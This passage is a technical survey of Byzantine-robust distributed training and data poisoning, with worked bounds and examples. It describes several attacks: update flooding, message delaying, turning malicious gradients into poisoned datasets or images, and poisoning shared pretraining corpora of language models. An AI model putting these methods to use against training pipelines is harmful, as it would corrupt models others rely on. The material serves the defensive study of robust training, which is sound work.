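Dahan and Levy (2025), in *Weight for Robustness*, limit the fraction of updates that come from Byzantine workers, rather than the fraction of workers that are Byzantine. They argue that counting workers is the wrong measure for asynchronous training because fast workers influence the model more than slow ones.

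In their algorithm, the server stores the latest vector from every worker. Each time a new vector arrives, the server combines all the stored vectors with a robust rule that weights each worker by the number of updates it has sent so far. For example, the weighted coordinate-wise median picks the value in each coordinate with half the total weight on either side.

The weights reflect how accurate the vectors are. Each honest worker sends a kind of running average of its gradients. Whenever it draws a new data sample, it computes the gradient of that sample at both its current and previous models, and uses the difference to bring the old average up to date. After $s$ updates, the expected squared error of this average is at most of order $1/s$, so a worker with 1,000 updates should get more weight than one with 10.

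For this algorithm, Dahan and Levy prove that the expected loss exceeds the minimum by at most the order of

$$\frac{g^*D + LD^2\,\bar\tau\sqrt{1 + c}}{T} + \frac{D\tilde\sigma\sqrt{1 + cn}}{\sqrt{T}}, \qquad \tilde\sigma^2 = 2\sigma^2 + 32D^2K^2\sigma_L^2 .$$

Here $D$ is the diameter of the set of permitted models, $g^*$ is the length of the gradient at the best permitted model, and $\bar\tau$ is the largest delay among the workers, averaged over the run. The constant $c$ measures the quality of the weighted rule, and $\sigma_L^2 \le L^2$ limits how quickly the gradient noise changes as the model moves. Both terms shrink to zero as $T$ grows, so there is no error floor. Dahan and Levy state that no earlier asynchronous Byzantine method, even with trusted data, had achieved this.

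The result needs stronger assumptions than the other theorems discussed here. The loss must be convex and the permitted models must form a bounded set, so the theorem doesn't cover neural networks. Each worker's delays must stay within a factor $K$ of its own shortest delay and be independent of the data samples. At every time $t$, at most a fraction $\lambda < 1/2$ of the updates so far may come from Byzantine workers.

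An attacker can break this last condition simply by sending faster. Suppose the 20 honest workers in the running example each send one update per second and the 5 Byzantine workers each send $r$. The Byzantine share is

$$\frac{5r}{5r + 20} = \frac{r}{r + 4},$$

which is 0.2 at equal speeds and reaches one half at $r = 4$. A single Byzantine worker among 25 would have to be 24 times as fast as the others. The guarantee weakens before the share reaches one half. For the weighted medians, $c = \left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{1 - 2\lambda}\right)^2$. This is 1.8 at equal speeds, about 9 when the Byzantine workers are 2.7 times as fast, and 400 when they are 3.8 times as fast.

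Because the condition applies at every $t$, an attacker can violate it most easily at the start. Taken literally, it requires the first two updates to be honest, since one Byzantine update out of two is already half. After 250,000 updates with a Byzantine share of 0.2, the attacker would need to send another 150,000 in a row to reach one half.

Flooding also affects $K$, because delay is measured in updates. If a flood makes the honest workers' delays five times as long, $K$ has to be at least 5. With $D = 1$, $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\sigma_L^2 = 1$, this raises $\tilde\sigma^2$ from 40 to 808.

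The server doesn't know which workers are Byzantine, so it cannot measure their share of the updates. It could limit every worker's share to less than one tenth, which would keep the combined share of any 5 workers below one half. Kardam's frequency filter does this in the long run, with a maximum share of 1/11 per worker, but it is slower as a result.

Dahan and Levy tested image classifiers on MNIST and CIFAR-10. In one CIFAR-10 test, 8 of 17 workers were Byzantine, and each worker's arrival frequency grew with the square of its number. Weighted rules gave higher accuracy than unweighted ones, with 30% of updates Byzantine in one attack and 40% in another. Dahan and Levy set these shares in advance, so the tests do not show what happens when an attacker floods the server. Otsuka and colleagues criticise the assumption for the same reason, saying it avoids the main difficulty.

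### Throttle

Otsuka and colleagues' algorithm, Throttle, accepts any number of updates from a worker but gives repeated ones less and less weight. Training proceeds in rounds, and all workers start a round from the same model. The server multiplies the step size by $1/n$ for a worker's first update in a round, by $1/q$ for its second, by $1/q^2$ for its third, and so on. When every worker has sent at least one update, the round ends. The server then cancels all computations in progress and sends everyone the current model. However often a worker answers, its total weight in one round is at most

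$$\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{q} + \frac{1}{q^2} + \dots = \frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{q - 1} .$$

For 25 workers and $q = 11$, this limit is $0.04 + 0.1 = 0.14$, so five Byzantine workers can contribute a total weight of up to 0.7, almost as much as the 0.8 from the first updates of the 20 honest workers. For $q = 51$, the limit is 0.06 for one worker and 0.3 for five. When $q$ is smaller than $n$, a worker's second update counts more than its first.

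Limiting the weights is not enough if the vectors can have any length, so the server also shortens repeated updates to at most a fixed length and applies a rule such as centred clipping to first updates. It has to process each first update before it has seen the others, so it needs a reference vector from an earlier round. Otsuka and colleagues prove that, without such outside information, no robust rule can work by transforming each vector separately and averaging the results. If 24 workers send $a$ and one sends $y$, a robust rule must return $a$ for every $y$. Setting $y = a$ shows that the transformation leaves every vector unchanged, so the rule is the plain average, which does depend on $y$.

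The convergence theorem sets no limit on delay or on the Byzantine share of updates. It assumes that all workers draw from the same data, that the loss is smooth, and that no honest stochastic gradient is longer than some number $g$. The server must shorten repeated updates to exactly this length. The proof gives the error floor

$$\theta\left(17\,c\,\delta\sigma^2 + \frac{34\,g^2b^2}{(q-1)^2}\right),$$

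where $c$ is the constant of the rule for first updates. The factor $\theta$ is the number of rounds divided by the total weight of all steps. It equals 1 if there are no repeated updates and is otherwise smaller. The first term comes from noise and the second from flooding. The second remains even if honest gradients are exact, and Otsuka and colleagues point out that momentum would not remove it.

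The next table gives the values for 25 workers, 5 of them Byzantine, with $g = 5$ and $\theta = 1$. The third column can be compared with 1, the total weight of the first updates from all workers.

| $q$ | Largest weight of one worker per round | Largest weight of all repeated updates | Flooding term in the floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 10.04 | 250 | 2,125,000 |
| 1.5 | 2.04 | 50 | 85,000 |
| 11 | 0.14 | 2.5 | 213 |
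| 51 | 0.06 | 0.5 | 8.5 |
| 501 | 0.042 | 0.05 | 0.085 |

At $q = 51$, repeated updates can lower $\theta$ only as far as two thirds, so the flooding term is at least 5.7, still above the squared gradient of 4 before training. At $q = 501$ the term is small, but repeated updates add at most 5% to the weight of a round, and training is almost synchronous. In general, the flooding term is $34\,\theta\,\delta^2g^2s^2$, where $s = n/(q-1)$ is the largest total weight of repeated updates. The theorem therefore guarantees robustness to flooding only if fast workers contribute little beyond their first update.

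The noise term is also large. With $\sigma^2 = 4$ and $\delta = 0.2$ it is $13.6\,c\,\theta$, so at $\theta = 1$ it stays below 4 only if $c$ is below about 0.3. Karimireddy and colleagues proved a constant of 4,000 for centred clipping, and their proof requires $\delta \le 0.1$.

Otsuka and colleagues' experiments used $q = 1.1$ and $q = 1.5$, for which the bound is useless. They trained a small network on MNIST with 5 Byzantine workers (the main text gives 25 workers in total, the appendix 20). In the flooding tests, the Byzantine workers supplied between 33% and 94% of all updates, sending vectors of length 10 either always in the same direction or in a new random direction each time. Throttle kept accuracy high throughout, while the strongest floods severely reduced the accuracy of several other methods. The paper shows these accuracies only as curves.

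A likely reason for this success is that honest workers also send repeated updates while the server waits for the slowest one. Each Byzantine worker's weight soon reaches its limit, while the honest workers' weights keep growing towards the same limit. The server also shortened repeated updates to length 1, which cut the Byzantine vectors to a tenth of their original length. The theorem covers this shortening only if every honest gradient already has length at most 1, and the authors say the shortening was usually active in these tests.

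Throttle did badly against an attack without heavy flooding, in which Byzantine workers supplied a third of the updates and sent $-6$ times the average of the latest honest vectors. Throttle reached 59.6% and 61.5%, while a version of BASGD with momentum reached 96.0% and Dahan and Levy's algorithm with a weighted geometric median reached 94.0%. Dahan and Levy's algorithm also uses momentum, and Otsuka and colleagues expect that adding it to Throttle would narrow the gap.

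Without Byzantine workers, Throttle was the most accurate method in the least-squares test with 32,000 gradients. Its loss near the end was 0.000007 above the minimum with $q = 1.1$ and 0.000003 with $q = 1.5$, compared with 0.00014 for asynchronous SGD.

### Workers that never answer

A Byzantine worker may also send nothing. Throttle ends a round only after every worker has answered, and the published algorithm has no time limit. If one worker never answers, the round never ends and the weights of all further updates shrink towards zero. With 25 workers and $q = 11$, the total weight of all steps cannot exceed 3.5, however many gradients the honest workers send. The convergence theorem still holds, but its first term, $4(f(x_0) - f^*)$ divided by the product of the step size and this total weight, cannot shrink to zero. With the largest permitted step size of 0.25, it stays above 9.

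Otsuka and colleagues tested a slow worker in the least-squares problem. It slept for 100 times its computing time after each gradient, and this had little effect on progress per gradient. But the worker still supplied 1.7% of the gradients, compared with the usual 2.5%, so the test provides little evidence about a worker that stops.

The methods respond to silence in different ways:

| Method | After one worker falls silent |
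|---|---|
| Synchronous training without a time limit | Training stops |
| Kardam | Training continues if at least $2b + 1$ workers remain active |
| BASGD | If a buffer stays empty too long, the server empties all buffers and redistributes the active workers |
| Dahan and Levy's weighted rule | Training continues with the worker's last vector, but the delay condition no longer holds |
| Throttle | The round never ends |

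The simplest remedy for Throttle would be a time limit, after which the server continues without the missing worker. An operator then has to assume that honest workers answer within a certain number of seconds. This is again a bound on delay, but an attacker can't break it merely by sending more updates, unless they slow down the network or the server. Honest workers that miss the limit contribute nothing to that round.

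### Waiting for a quorum

A server can avoid choosing a time limit by waiting for a fixed number of answers, called a quorum. If up to $b$ workers may stay silent, the server can wait for at most $n - b$ answers without risking waiting forever, or 20 out of 25 in the running example. All 20 may be honest, but if the 5 Byzantine workers answer quickly, the server receives their 5 vectors and 15 honest ones, and ignores the 5 slowest honest workers.

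The Byzantine fraction then rises from 20% to 25%. The lowest possible robustness coefficient, $b/(n - 2b)$, rises from 1/3 to 1/2 when $n$ is replaced by the 20 vectors received, and the coefficient proved for the trimmed mean rises from 2.67 to 4.5. Honest vectors must still be a majority of those received, so $b$ must be below $n/3$, where $n$ is the total number of workers. With 25 workers, the server can tolerate at most 8 Byzantine ones, compared with 12 if it receives all 25 vectors.

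If honest workers hold different data, the result also depends on which workers the server leaves out. Suppose 5 slow honest workers have the loss $\frac{1}{2}(x-4)^2$ and the other 15 honest workers have $\frac{1}{2}x^2$. The average honest loss has its minimum at $x = 1$. The 5 Byzantine workers answer quickly in every round and send exactly the gradients of $\frac{1}{2}x^2$. The server receives 20 identical vectors, so every robust rule returns their common value and the model settles at $x = 0$, where the squared gradient of the average honest loss is 1. No aggregation rule can detect this attack, because every vector the server receives is the correct gradient for some honest worker.

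An attacker that can delay other workers' messages has more control, even if all honest workers share the same data. Suppose the model has one parameter, the true gradient is 0, and 20 honest workers each send it with normally distributed noise of variance 4. The attacker sees the 20 values and delays the 5 largest. The remaining 15 average about $-0.81$. If the Byzantine workers also send this average, the plain average of the quorum has a squared error of about 0.66, although no value looks unusual. The attacker can repeat this in every round, so a smaller step size does not remove the error. Koloskova and colleagues and Dahan and Levy both exclude this attack by assuming that a gradient's arrival time is independent of its data sample. An operator who relies on either theorem therefore has to check who controls the network as well as who controls the workers.

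## When the attacker controls the data of a few workers

An attacker who cannot change the program that computes a worker's gradients may still be able to change the data it runs on. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a large organisation that trains a spam filter on its users' email. Hackers with a few accounts can mark spam as legitimate mail, and the software then computes correct gradients from wrong labels.

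Any theorem that tolerates $b$ Byzantine workers covers this case, because a Byzantine worker may send any vector, including the gradient of poisoned data. Each worker with poisoned data counts towards $b$, even if the attacker changed only a few of its records, and the loss $f$ in the theorem excludes all of that worker's data.

The theorem's bound may be too pessimistic, however, because it also covers attacks that poisoned data cannot produce. Suppose a worker's loss is $\frac{1}{2}(x-a)^2$ and the attacker chooses $a$. The worker sends $x - a$, which the attacker can set to any number in a single round, but $a$ then stays fixed. If $x$ barely changes between rounds, the worker cannot send 5 in one and $-5$ in the next, as a Byzantine worker could. How much this restriction weakens the attack depends on the learning problem and the aggregation rule.

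### Turning a gradient attack into a dataset

For one class of systems, the restriction costs the attacker almost nothing, as Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022) proved in *An Equivalence Between Data Poisoning and Byzantine Gradient Attacks*. They study personalised federated learning, in which each user $i$ has a local model $y_i$ and the server keeps a global model $x$. In one version, training minimises

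$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}_i(y_i) + \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|x - y_i\|^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_i$ is the loss on user $i$'s data and the second sum keeps the local models close to the global one. Each user sends the gradient of their own term in the second sum, $x - y_i$. The server adds up these vectors and takes a step.

The theorem assumes a learning guarantee. If a user labels enough data with a preferred model, training must return a local model arbitrarily close to it, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, whatever data the other users supply. Farhadkhani and colleagues prove that linear and logistic regression have this property when the local loss is a sum over data points, which gives users with more data more control over their own local models.

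Suppose the local losses are convex, the step size is constant, and one user wants to move the global model to some target. By the theorem, the user can do this with gradients that converge if and only if they can bring the global model as close to the target as they like by choosing a dataset.

Suppose 24 honest users have so much data that their local models stay at 0, and a 25th user wants the global model to be 1. At $x = 1$ each honest user sends a gradient of 1, so the attacker's gradient must converge to $-24$ to cancel theirs. The attacker converts this gradient into data in two steps. It first finds the local model that would send the gradient, which is $y = 1 - (-24) = 25$, and then labels many random inputs with that model. By the learning guarantee, training on this data returns a local model close to 25, so the global model, which is the average of all 25 local models, is close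 to 1.

The attacker may need few data points. In linear regression one is enough, but its input must grow in proportion to the number of users and its label in proportion to the square of that number, so a simple outlier test could catch it. In an experiment with a linear classifier on MNIST, 10 honest users had 6,000 images each. The attacker wanted the global model to label every 0 as a 1, every 1 as a 2, and so on, and achieved this with 2,000 data points. Many of these were invalid images with pixel values outside the normal range. The attack also worked with valid images but needed far more of them.

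This attack succeeded because the server added up messages without limiting their length. If the second sum uses the distances $\|x - y_i\|$ instead of their squares, no user's message can be longer than 1, and the global model behaves like a geometric median of the local ones. In the example with 24 honest users, the global model would stay at 0. The equivalence still holds, but only because neither kind of attack can reach the target. In the MNIST experiment, a gradient attack that had defeated the squared version failed against the unsquared one. Boudou, Le Bars and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization under Byzantine & Poisoning Attacks*, object that the theorem covers only distributed SGD without a robust rule, so it does not establish that the two threats are equally harmful to a server that uses Krum or the trimmed mean.

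### Impossibility results that carry over

Because of the equivalence, limits on Byzantine learning also apply to learning from poisoned data. Suppose each honest user has a preferred model and supplies as much data as the algorithm requires. Farhadkhani and colleagues show that no algorithm can guarantee anything about the average of these preferred models if half or more of the users are malicious. If $b$ of the $n$ users are malicious and $b$ is less than half of $n$, no algorithm can guarantee an error below $b/(n-b)$ times the largest distance between two honest users' preferred models. This factor is 0.25 for 5 malicious users out of 25 and 0.92 for 12 out of 25.

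The earlier example with minima at 0 and 4 shows why poisoning is enough, because all 25 workers compute their gradients correctly in both situations. The server must return 0 in case the 20 agreeing workers are the honest ones. In the other situation the correct answer is 1, so returning 0 gives an error of a quarter of the distance between the minima.

Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*, use the same argument to decide whether protection against Byzantine workers is excessive when the only threat is poisoned data. They assume that the loss is smooth and satisfies the Polyak-Łojasiewicz condition with constant $\mu$, that the honest gradients have a spread of at most $G^2$, and that workers draw fresh samples in every round. Under poisoning, no algorithm of the usual gradient-based kind can guarantee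 a final loss closer to the minimum than the order of

$$\frac{b}{n}\cdot\frac{G^2}{\mu}.$$

The trimmed mean with worker momentum achieves this order even against Byzantine workers, provided $b/n$ stays clearly below one half. The paper concludes that Byzantine protection is not excessive, since a method designed only for poisoning could not guarantee a better order.

The conclusion is weaker for a particular run, because the order leaves out large constants. With 5 of 25 workers poisoned, $L = \mu = 1$ and $G^2 = 0.3$, the argument with two situations shows that no algorithm can guarantee a loss less than 0.0125 above the minimum. The theorem for the trimmed mean guarantees at best a gap of $9\kappa G^2/(2\mu) = 3.6$, which is nearly 300 times as large and exceeds the initial gap of 2. After 10,000 rounds with $\sigma^2 = 4$, noise adds another 4.8 to the bound. A defence that exploits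 the limits of poisoned data could do far better than this guarantee without contradicting the lower bound.

### Poisoned images for neural networks

The equivalence theorem does not cover whole neural networks. One reason is that swapping two neurons changes the parameters but not the function the network computes, so a user's data cannot determine one preferred set of parameters. The theorem can apply if all layers except the last are fixed, but the attacker then has to find inputs that the fixed layers map to chosen vectors.

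Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, tested the idea on full networks. Their attacker first computes the malicious gradient it wants to send, then adjusts the pixels of some starting images step by step to bring the gradient they produce as close as possible to the malicious one. Privacy attacks use the same technique to reconstruct private images from the gradients a worker sends. A solution certainly exists in that case, because real images produced the gradient, but a malicious gradient may have no matching image, since a CIFAR-10 image has only 3,072 adjustable numbers and a network usually has many more parameters.

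The most effective of the three attacks imitated with poisoned images was "Little Is Enough". It sends the average clean gradient, shifted in each coordinate by a multiple of the standard deviation, so the vector looks ordinary. With SGD and plain averaging, training diverged in 3 of 4 runs when 1% of each batch was poisoned. Plain averaging was then replaced with MultiKrum, which averages the vectors with the lowest Krum scores and was set to tolerate 10% malicious vectors. Poisoning 5% of the batch still reduced accuracy drastically. At that level, MultiKrum accepted 91% of the poisoned images made to imitate Little Is Enough, but almost none of those made for the other two attacks.

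Poisoned images still did less damage than the gradients they imitated. With the Adam optimizer and plain averaging, an attacker who sent 1% of the gradients directly could use any of the three attacks to reduce accuracy to about 10%, the level of random guessing. The poisoned images only slowed training. When 20% of each batch was poisoned to imitate the "Little Is Enough" attack, the best validation accuracy fell from 67.1% to 62.1%, and the network took 22 passes through the data to reach its best accuracy instead of 4. Vision transformers, a newer type of image network, were also harder to damage.

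The attacker in these experiments has more power than in the usual form of data poisoning, because it sees the current parameters and creates new images for every step instead of being restricted to a fixed dataset. It also needs clean data similar to the training data. An attacker who can feed new data to a worker in each round might meet these conditions, because the worker receives the current model, but someone who altered a hospital's records before training could not. According to Bouaziz and colleagues, earlier attacks that inserted poison just once had reduced neural networks' accuracy only slightly.

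### How much the trained model depends on one sample

The comparisons so far concern how well training minimises its target. Boudou and colleagues found that the two threats differ in their effect on generalization, which they study through stability. Suppose two models are trained on datasets that differ in one sample of one honest worker. If the expected difference between the models' losses is at most $\varepsilon$ on every possible data point, the expected generalization error is also at most $\varepsilon$.

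Their main results concern smooth convex losses for which no sample's gradient is longer than some number $C$. The server uses a rule called SMEA, which looks for the group of $n - b$ vectors whose largest variance in any direction is smallest, and averages that group. With $b = 5$ and 25 workers, there are 53,130 groups to compare. If each honest worker has $m$ samples and $\gamma \le 1/L$, the bounds are

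$$\varepsilon_{\text{poisoning}} = 2\gamma C^2T\left(\frac{b}{n-b} + \frac{1}{(n-b)m}\right), \qquad \varepsilon_{\text{Byzantine}} = 2\gamma C^2T\left(\sqrt{\kappa} + \frac{1}{(n-b)m}\right).$$

In each bracket, the last term is the effect of the changed sample itself, and the first term comes from the malicious workers. Under poisoning, every worker sends the gradient of a smooth convex loss, so if the server averaged the same group in both runs, these gradient steps would not move the two models further apart. But the changed sample may change which group SMEA selects. Two groups differ in at most $b$ members, and no gradient is longer than $C$, so their averages differ by at most $2Cb/(n-b)$. Multiplying this by the step size and the number of rounds bounds the distance between the models, and multiplying by $C$ again bounds the difference in loss.

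A Byzantine worker can react to the changed sample by sending completely different vectors in the two runs. The server's update can then be wrong by up to $\sqrt{\kappa}\,C$ in each run, in opposite directions, so the models can move apart by up to $2\gamma\sqrt{\kappa}\,C$ per round.

Boudou and colleagues summarise the Byzantine rate as $\sqrt{b/(n-2b)}$, the smallest value $\sqrt{\kappa}$ can have for any rule. The value proved for SMEA is larger, as these figures for 25 workers show.

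| Malicious workers | Poisoning, $b/(n-b)$ | Byzantine, lowest possible $\sqrt{\kappa}$ | Byzantine, $\sqrt{\kappa}$ proved for SMEA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 1.33 |
| 12 | 0.92 | 3.46 | 25.0 |

With 5 malicious workers, the Byzantine term is 2.3 times the poisoning term with the lowest possible $\kappa$ and 5.3 times with the proved $\kappa$. With 12 malicious workers, the ratios are 3.8 and 27.

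Neither bound is useful for a long run. With $\gamma = 0.05$, $C = 1$ and 10,000 rounds, the factor in front of the brackets is 1,000, so 5 poisoned workers alone contribute 250 to the bound on the difference in loss. If the loss is strongly convex, the factor becomes $2C^2/\mu$ and no longer grows with the number of rounds. For $\mu = C = 1$, the 5 workers then contribute 0.5 under poisoning and 2.7 under a Byzantine attack.

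The poisoning bound is tight up to a constant, because Boudou and colleagues construct a problem where the instability reaches that order. They have no matching lower bound for Byzantine attacks, so comparing the two formulas does not prove that Byzantine attacks are worse. Their evidence for a real gap is an experiment with 15 workers, 1 to 7 of them malicious. After 5 rounds, a Byzantine attack designed for the problem produced clearly more instability than the best poisoning attack. In this problem, the generalization error equals the difference between the two trained parameters divided by $4(n-b)$, which is 32 when 7 workers are malicious. The gap in generalization is therefore much smaller than the gap in stability.

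The 2024 result that the two threats lead to errors of the same order is compatible with a gap in generalization, because it assumes that workers draw fresh samples in every round and so have no fixed training set for the model to overfit. Most real runs reuse their data. For neural networks, Boudou and colleagues prove only upper bounds. With SGD and the trimmed mean, the poisoning bound shrinks in proportion to $1/m$ as workers receive more data, and the Byzantine bound shrinks more slowly.

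### When the plain average beats robust rules

Poisoned data can also be so limited in its effect that a robust rule does more harm than the attack. Let $\bar g$ be the average honest gradient, and suppose that no poisoned worker's gradient is further than $P$ from it. If the server averages all $n$ vectors, the error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i - \bar g = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j\ \text{poisoned}}(g_j - \bar g),$$

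and its length is at most $\delta P$. This gives the mean a finite error floor, which it cannot have against Byzantine workers because $P$ would be unlimited. A robust rule's error depends instead on how much the honest workers differ. If no honest worker's gradient is further than $\xi$ from $\bar g$, the error of a rule with coefficient $\kappa$ is at most $\sqrt{\kappa}\,\xi$.

Suppose there are 20 honest workers, 15 with the loss $\frac{1}{2}x^2$ and 5 with the loss $\frac{1}{2}(x-4)^2$. The average honest loss then has its minimum at $x = 1$, and $\xi = 3$. Five more workers have poisoned data and the loss $\frac{1}{2}(x-a)^2$. With exact gradients, gradient descent using the trimmed mean converges to $x = 0$ for each of the following values of $a$.

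| Poisoned data, $a$ | Distance $P$ | Mean settles at | Squared gradient, mean | Squared gradient, trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1 |
| $-4$ | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| $-100$ | 101 | $-19.2$ | 408 | 1 |

The trimmed mean always discards the 5 honest workers with unusual data. This helps only if the poisoned workers would otherwise do more damage than losing those 5 does, which here means $P > 5$.

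Peng and colleagues proved a general version for workers that use momentum. The error floor is $\delta^2P^2$ for the mean and $\kappa\xi^2$ for a robust rule, up to the same constant factor. (Their coefficient $\rho$ corresponds to $\sqrt{\kappa}$.) The mean therefore has the better guarantee when $\delta P < \sqrt{\kappa}\,\xi$. With 5 of 25 workers poisoned, this means $P < 1.7\,\xi$ for a rule with the lowest possible coefficient, and $P < 8.2\,\xi$ for the trimmed mean with its proved coefficient of $\kappa = 2.67$.

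The condition is plausible if the attacker can change only labels. In softmax regression, a standard linear classifier for several classes, a sample's gradient is never longer than twice the length of its input, whatever the label, so false labels cannot make gradients arbitrarily long. If each honest worker holds a single class that no other honest worker has, $\xi$ is as large as $P$ up to a constant factor. Peng and colleagues show that the mean then has the best possible order of error among all algorithms that treat workers alike, however many workers are poisoned. If the honest workers hold the same data, $\xi$ is zero and the condition fails.

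Their experiments used 10 workers, one of them poisoned. The poisoned worker changed each digit's label from $k$ to $9-k$, or to the label to which the current model gave the lowest probability. They compared the mean with the trimmed mean, centred clipping and two other defences, FABA and LFighter.

With shuffled data, the mean gave clearly lower accuracy than the other rules for softmax regression on MNIST. When each worker held a single class, the mean gave the highest accuracy, and the measured values of $P$ and $\xi$ were close to each other. The mean was also best with single-class workers for a small network on MNIST and a convolutional network on CIFAR-10, where the trimmed mean failed. No method reached the accuracy of training without an attack. Reaching it would have been hard because the poisoned worker held all the images of one class, so no worker supplied correct labels for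 that class.

In another test on MNIST, Peng and colleagues varied how unevenly they split the data and how many labels the attacker flipped. With a Dirichlet parameter of 0.01, the most uneven split, the mean was best at every level of flipping. At 0.03, it was best unless the attacker flipped all labels. Both splits are much more uneven than the one Ruan and colleagues used in their MNIST tests with Byzantine workers, which had a parameter of 0.1.

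### Choosing between the mean and a robust rule

Suppose an attacker controls the data of 5 of the 25 workers in the running example. The operator first has to find out who controls the machines. The mean is safe only if every worker computes its gradient correctly. If an attacker or a hardware fault might affect even one machine, the server needs a robust rule.

When outsiders own the machines, Boudou and colleagues suggest using zero-knowledge proofs. These let a worker prove, without revealing its data, that it computed its update from a dataset it committed to earlier and that the data lie in an allowed range. The attacker can still poison the dataset before committing to it, but can no longer send arbitrary vectors.

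If the computation is trustworthy, the operator can compare the error floors. With exact gradients, $G^2 = 0.3$ and $B = 0$, the trimmed mean's floor is $\kappa G^2 = 0.8$, and an ideal rule's floor would be 0.1. The mean's floor is $\delta^2P^2 = 0.04P^2$. The mean therefore has a better guarantee than the trimmed mean if $P$ is below about 4.5, and a better guarantee than the ideal rule if $P$ is below about 1.6. Noise hardly changes the result for the mean. With $\sigma^2 = 4$ for all workers and a step size of 0.05, its bound after 10,000 rounds is $0.016 + 0.04P^2$.

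This comparison requires an upper limit on $P$. If no sample, clean or poisoned, can have a gradient longer than 5, then $P$ is at most 10, and the mean's floor could be as high as 4, which guarantees nothing. An attacker who can change only labels may be limited to a much smaller $P$. One who can also change inputs can use extreme values to lengthen the gradients, so the workers' software should reject inputs outside the normal range.

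If the honest workers all draw from the same data, as in the first version of the running example, $G$ is zero. A robust rule is then the better choice because, with worker momentum, it has no error floor, while the mean's floor of $0.04P^2$ remains however long training lasts.

Between these cases, the proved coefficients are too loose to show whether the mean or a robust rule is better, so a trial is more informative. The operator can split trusted data the way data is split among the real workers, falsify the labels in 5 workers' shares, and train once with the mean and once with each candidate rule. The trial should include several ways of choosing the false labels, because the mean's error depends on the attack much more than a robust rule's does.

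## When the attacker can reach the data that honest workers use

In many runs, all workers read from one shared corpus, often text collected from the public web. An attacker who adds documents to that corpus affects the data available to every worker without controlling any machine. No worker is Byzantine, so the convergence theorems apply with $b = 0$, but they guarantee convergence for a loss defined on data that includes the attacker's documents.

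### How the proofs define the honest loss

The proofs need each honest gradient to equal, on average, the gradient of the worker's loss. In their 2024 paper on data poisoning, Farhadkhani and colleagues make this true by definition. If worker $i$ samples from a distribution $\mathcal{D}_i$, and $\ell(x, z)$ is the loss of model $x$ on sample $z$, the worker's loss is

$$f_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathcal{D}_i}\,[\ell(x, z)].$$

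When $f_i$ is defined as the expected loss over $\mathcal{D}_i$, the gradient on a random sample from $\mathcal{D}_i$ is an unbiased estimate of $\nabla f_i$, whatever $\mathcal{D}_i$ contains. An attacker who changes $\mathcal{D}_i$ also changes $f_i$, and training approaches a stationary point of the changed loss.

In one section of the same paper, some of every worker's data points may be corrupt. The paper redefines $\mathcal{D}_i$ there as the uniform distribution over the uncorrupted points, so the target is again the intended loss. But the workers don't know which points are corrupt, and a gradient computed on all the points is a biased estimate of the intended loss's gradient. The standard algorithm therefore no longer suffices, and each worker has to filter its own samples.

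A theorem also assumes that constants $\sigma$, $G$ and $B$ exist for the honest workers' data, and treats them as fixed. Its assumptions allow an attacker to have supplied part of the data that determine these constants.

### One percent of a shared corpus

Suppose all 25 workers in the running example are honest and draw from the same corpus, of which a share $\varepsilon = 0.01$ is poisoned. With $f_c$ for the average loss on the clean samples and $f_p$ for the average loss on the poisoned ones, the workers minimise

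$$f_\varepsilon(x) = (1 - \varepsilon)\,f_c(x) + \varepsilon f_p(x).$$

At a stationary point, the gradient of this sum is zero, so

$$\nabla f_c(x) = -\frac{\varepsilon}{1 - \varepsilon}\,\nabla f_p(x).$$

If the poison gradient has length 5 there, the clean gradient has length 0.0505, and its square is 0.0026. For comparison, the bound for an all-honest run of 10,000 rounds was 0.016.

A robust aggregation rule does not correct this error. If each worker computes its gradient on 1,000 samples, about 10 of them are poisoned, and every worker's gradient moves by roughly the same amount in the same direction, so none is an outlier. A poisoned gradient can stand out only when each worker uses very few samples. If each worker uses a single sample, about 22% of rounds contain at least one poisoned vector, and rounds with more than five are extremely rare. A rule that tolerates five Byzantine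 workers can then limit the poison's effect, but it also tends to discard rare legitimate samples, as Karimireddy and colleagues' tests on unbalanced digits showed.

The damage in this example is small because the poison gradient is short. With clean loss $\frac{1}{2}x^2$ and poison loss $\frac{1}{2}(x - a)^2$, the model settles at $\varepsilon a$, which is 0.05 for $a = 5$ but 10 for $a = 1{,}000$. Limiting the length of each sample's gradient therefore matters here too.

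*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (Halder, Dey and Pehlevan, 2026) proves a general version. If the losses are smooth enough and the clean loss curves upward in every direction at its minimum, a small share $\varepsilon$ of poisoned data moves the minimum in proportion to $\varepsilon$ and raises the clean loss in proportion to $\varepsilon^2$. Cutting the share of poison to a tenth would then cut the increase in clean loss to a hundredth.

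Their own training runs with language models did not show this square law. They measured perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts text, and found that its relative increase on clean text was roughly proportional to $\varepsilon^a$. The exponent $a$ was not a whole number, and it changed with model size and during training. Halder and colleagues suggest that rare but informative examples cause the difference, though this remains a hypothesis for language models. In a simplified model of such data, they derive an exponent of $q/(q+2)$ or $2 - 2/q$, depending on how much data there is per parameter, where a smaller $q$ means more extreme values. For $q = 3$ these are 0.6 and 1.33. With an exponent of 0.6, reducing the poison to a tenth still leaves about a quarter of the damage.

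### Poison that helps Byzantine workers

An attacker can also add data that leave the average gradient unchanged but increase the spread of the honest vectors. Byzantine workers can then do more damage without standing out.

Suppose each honest worker computes its gradient on one sample, and $\sigma^2 = 4$ for clean data. The attacker fills 1% of the corpus with pairs of samples whose gradients lie 20 away from the clean average in opposite directions. The deviations in each pair cancel, so the stationary points don't move, but the variance rises to $0.99 \times 4 + 0.01 \times 400 \approx 8$. With 5 Byzantine workers, the trimmed mean's coefficient then allows a squared error of about 20 in one round, up from about 10.

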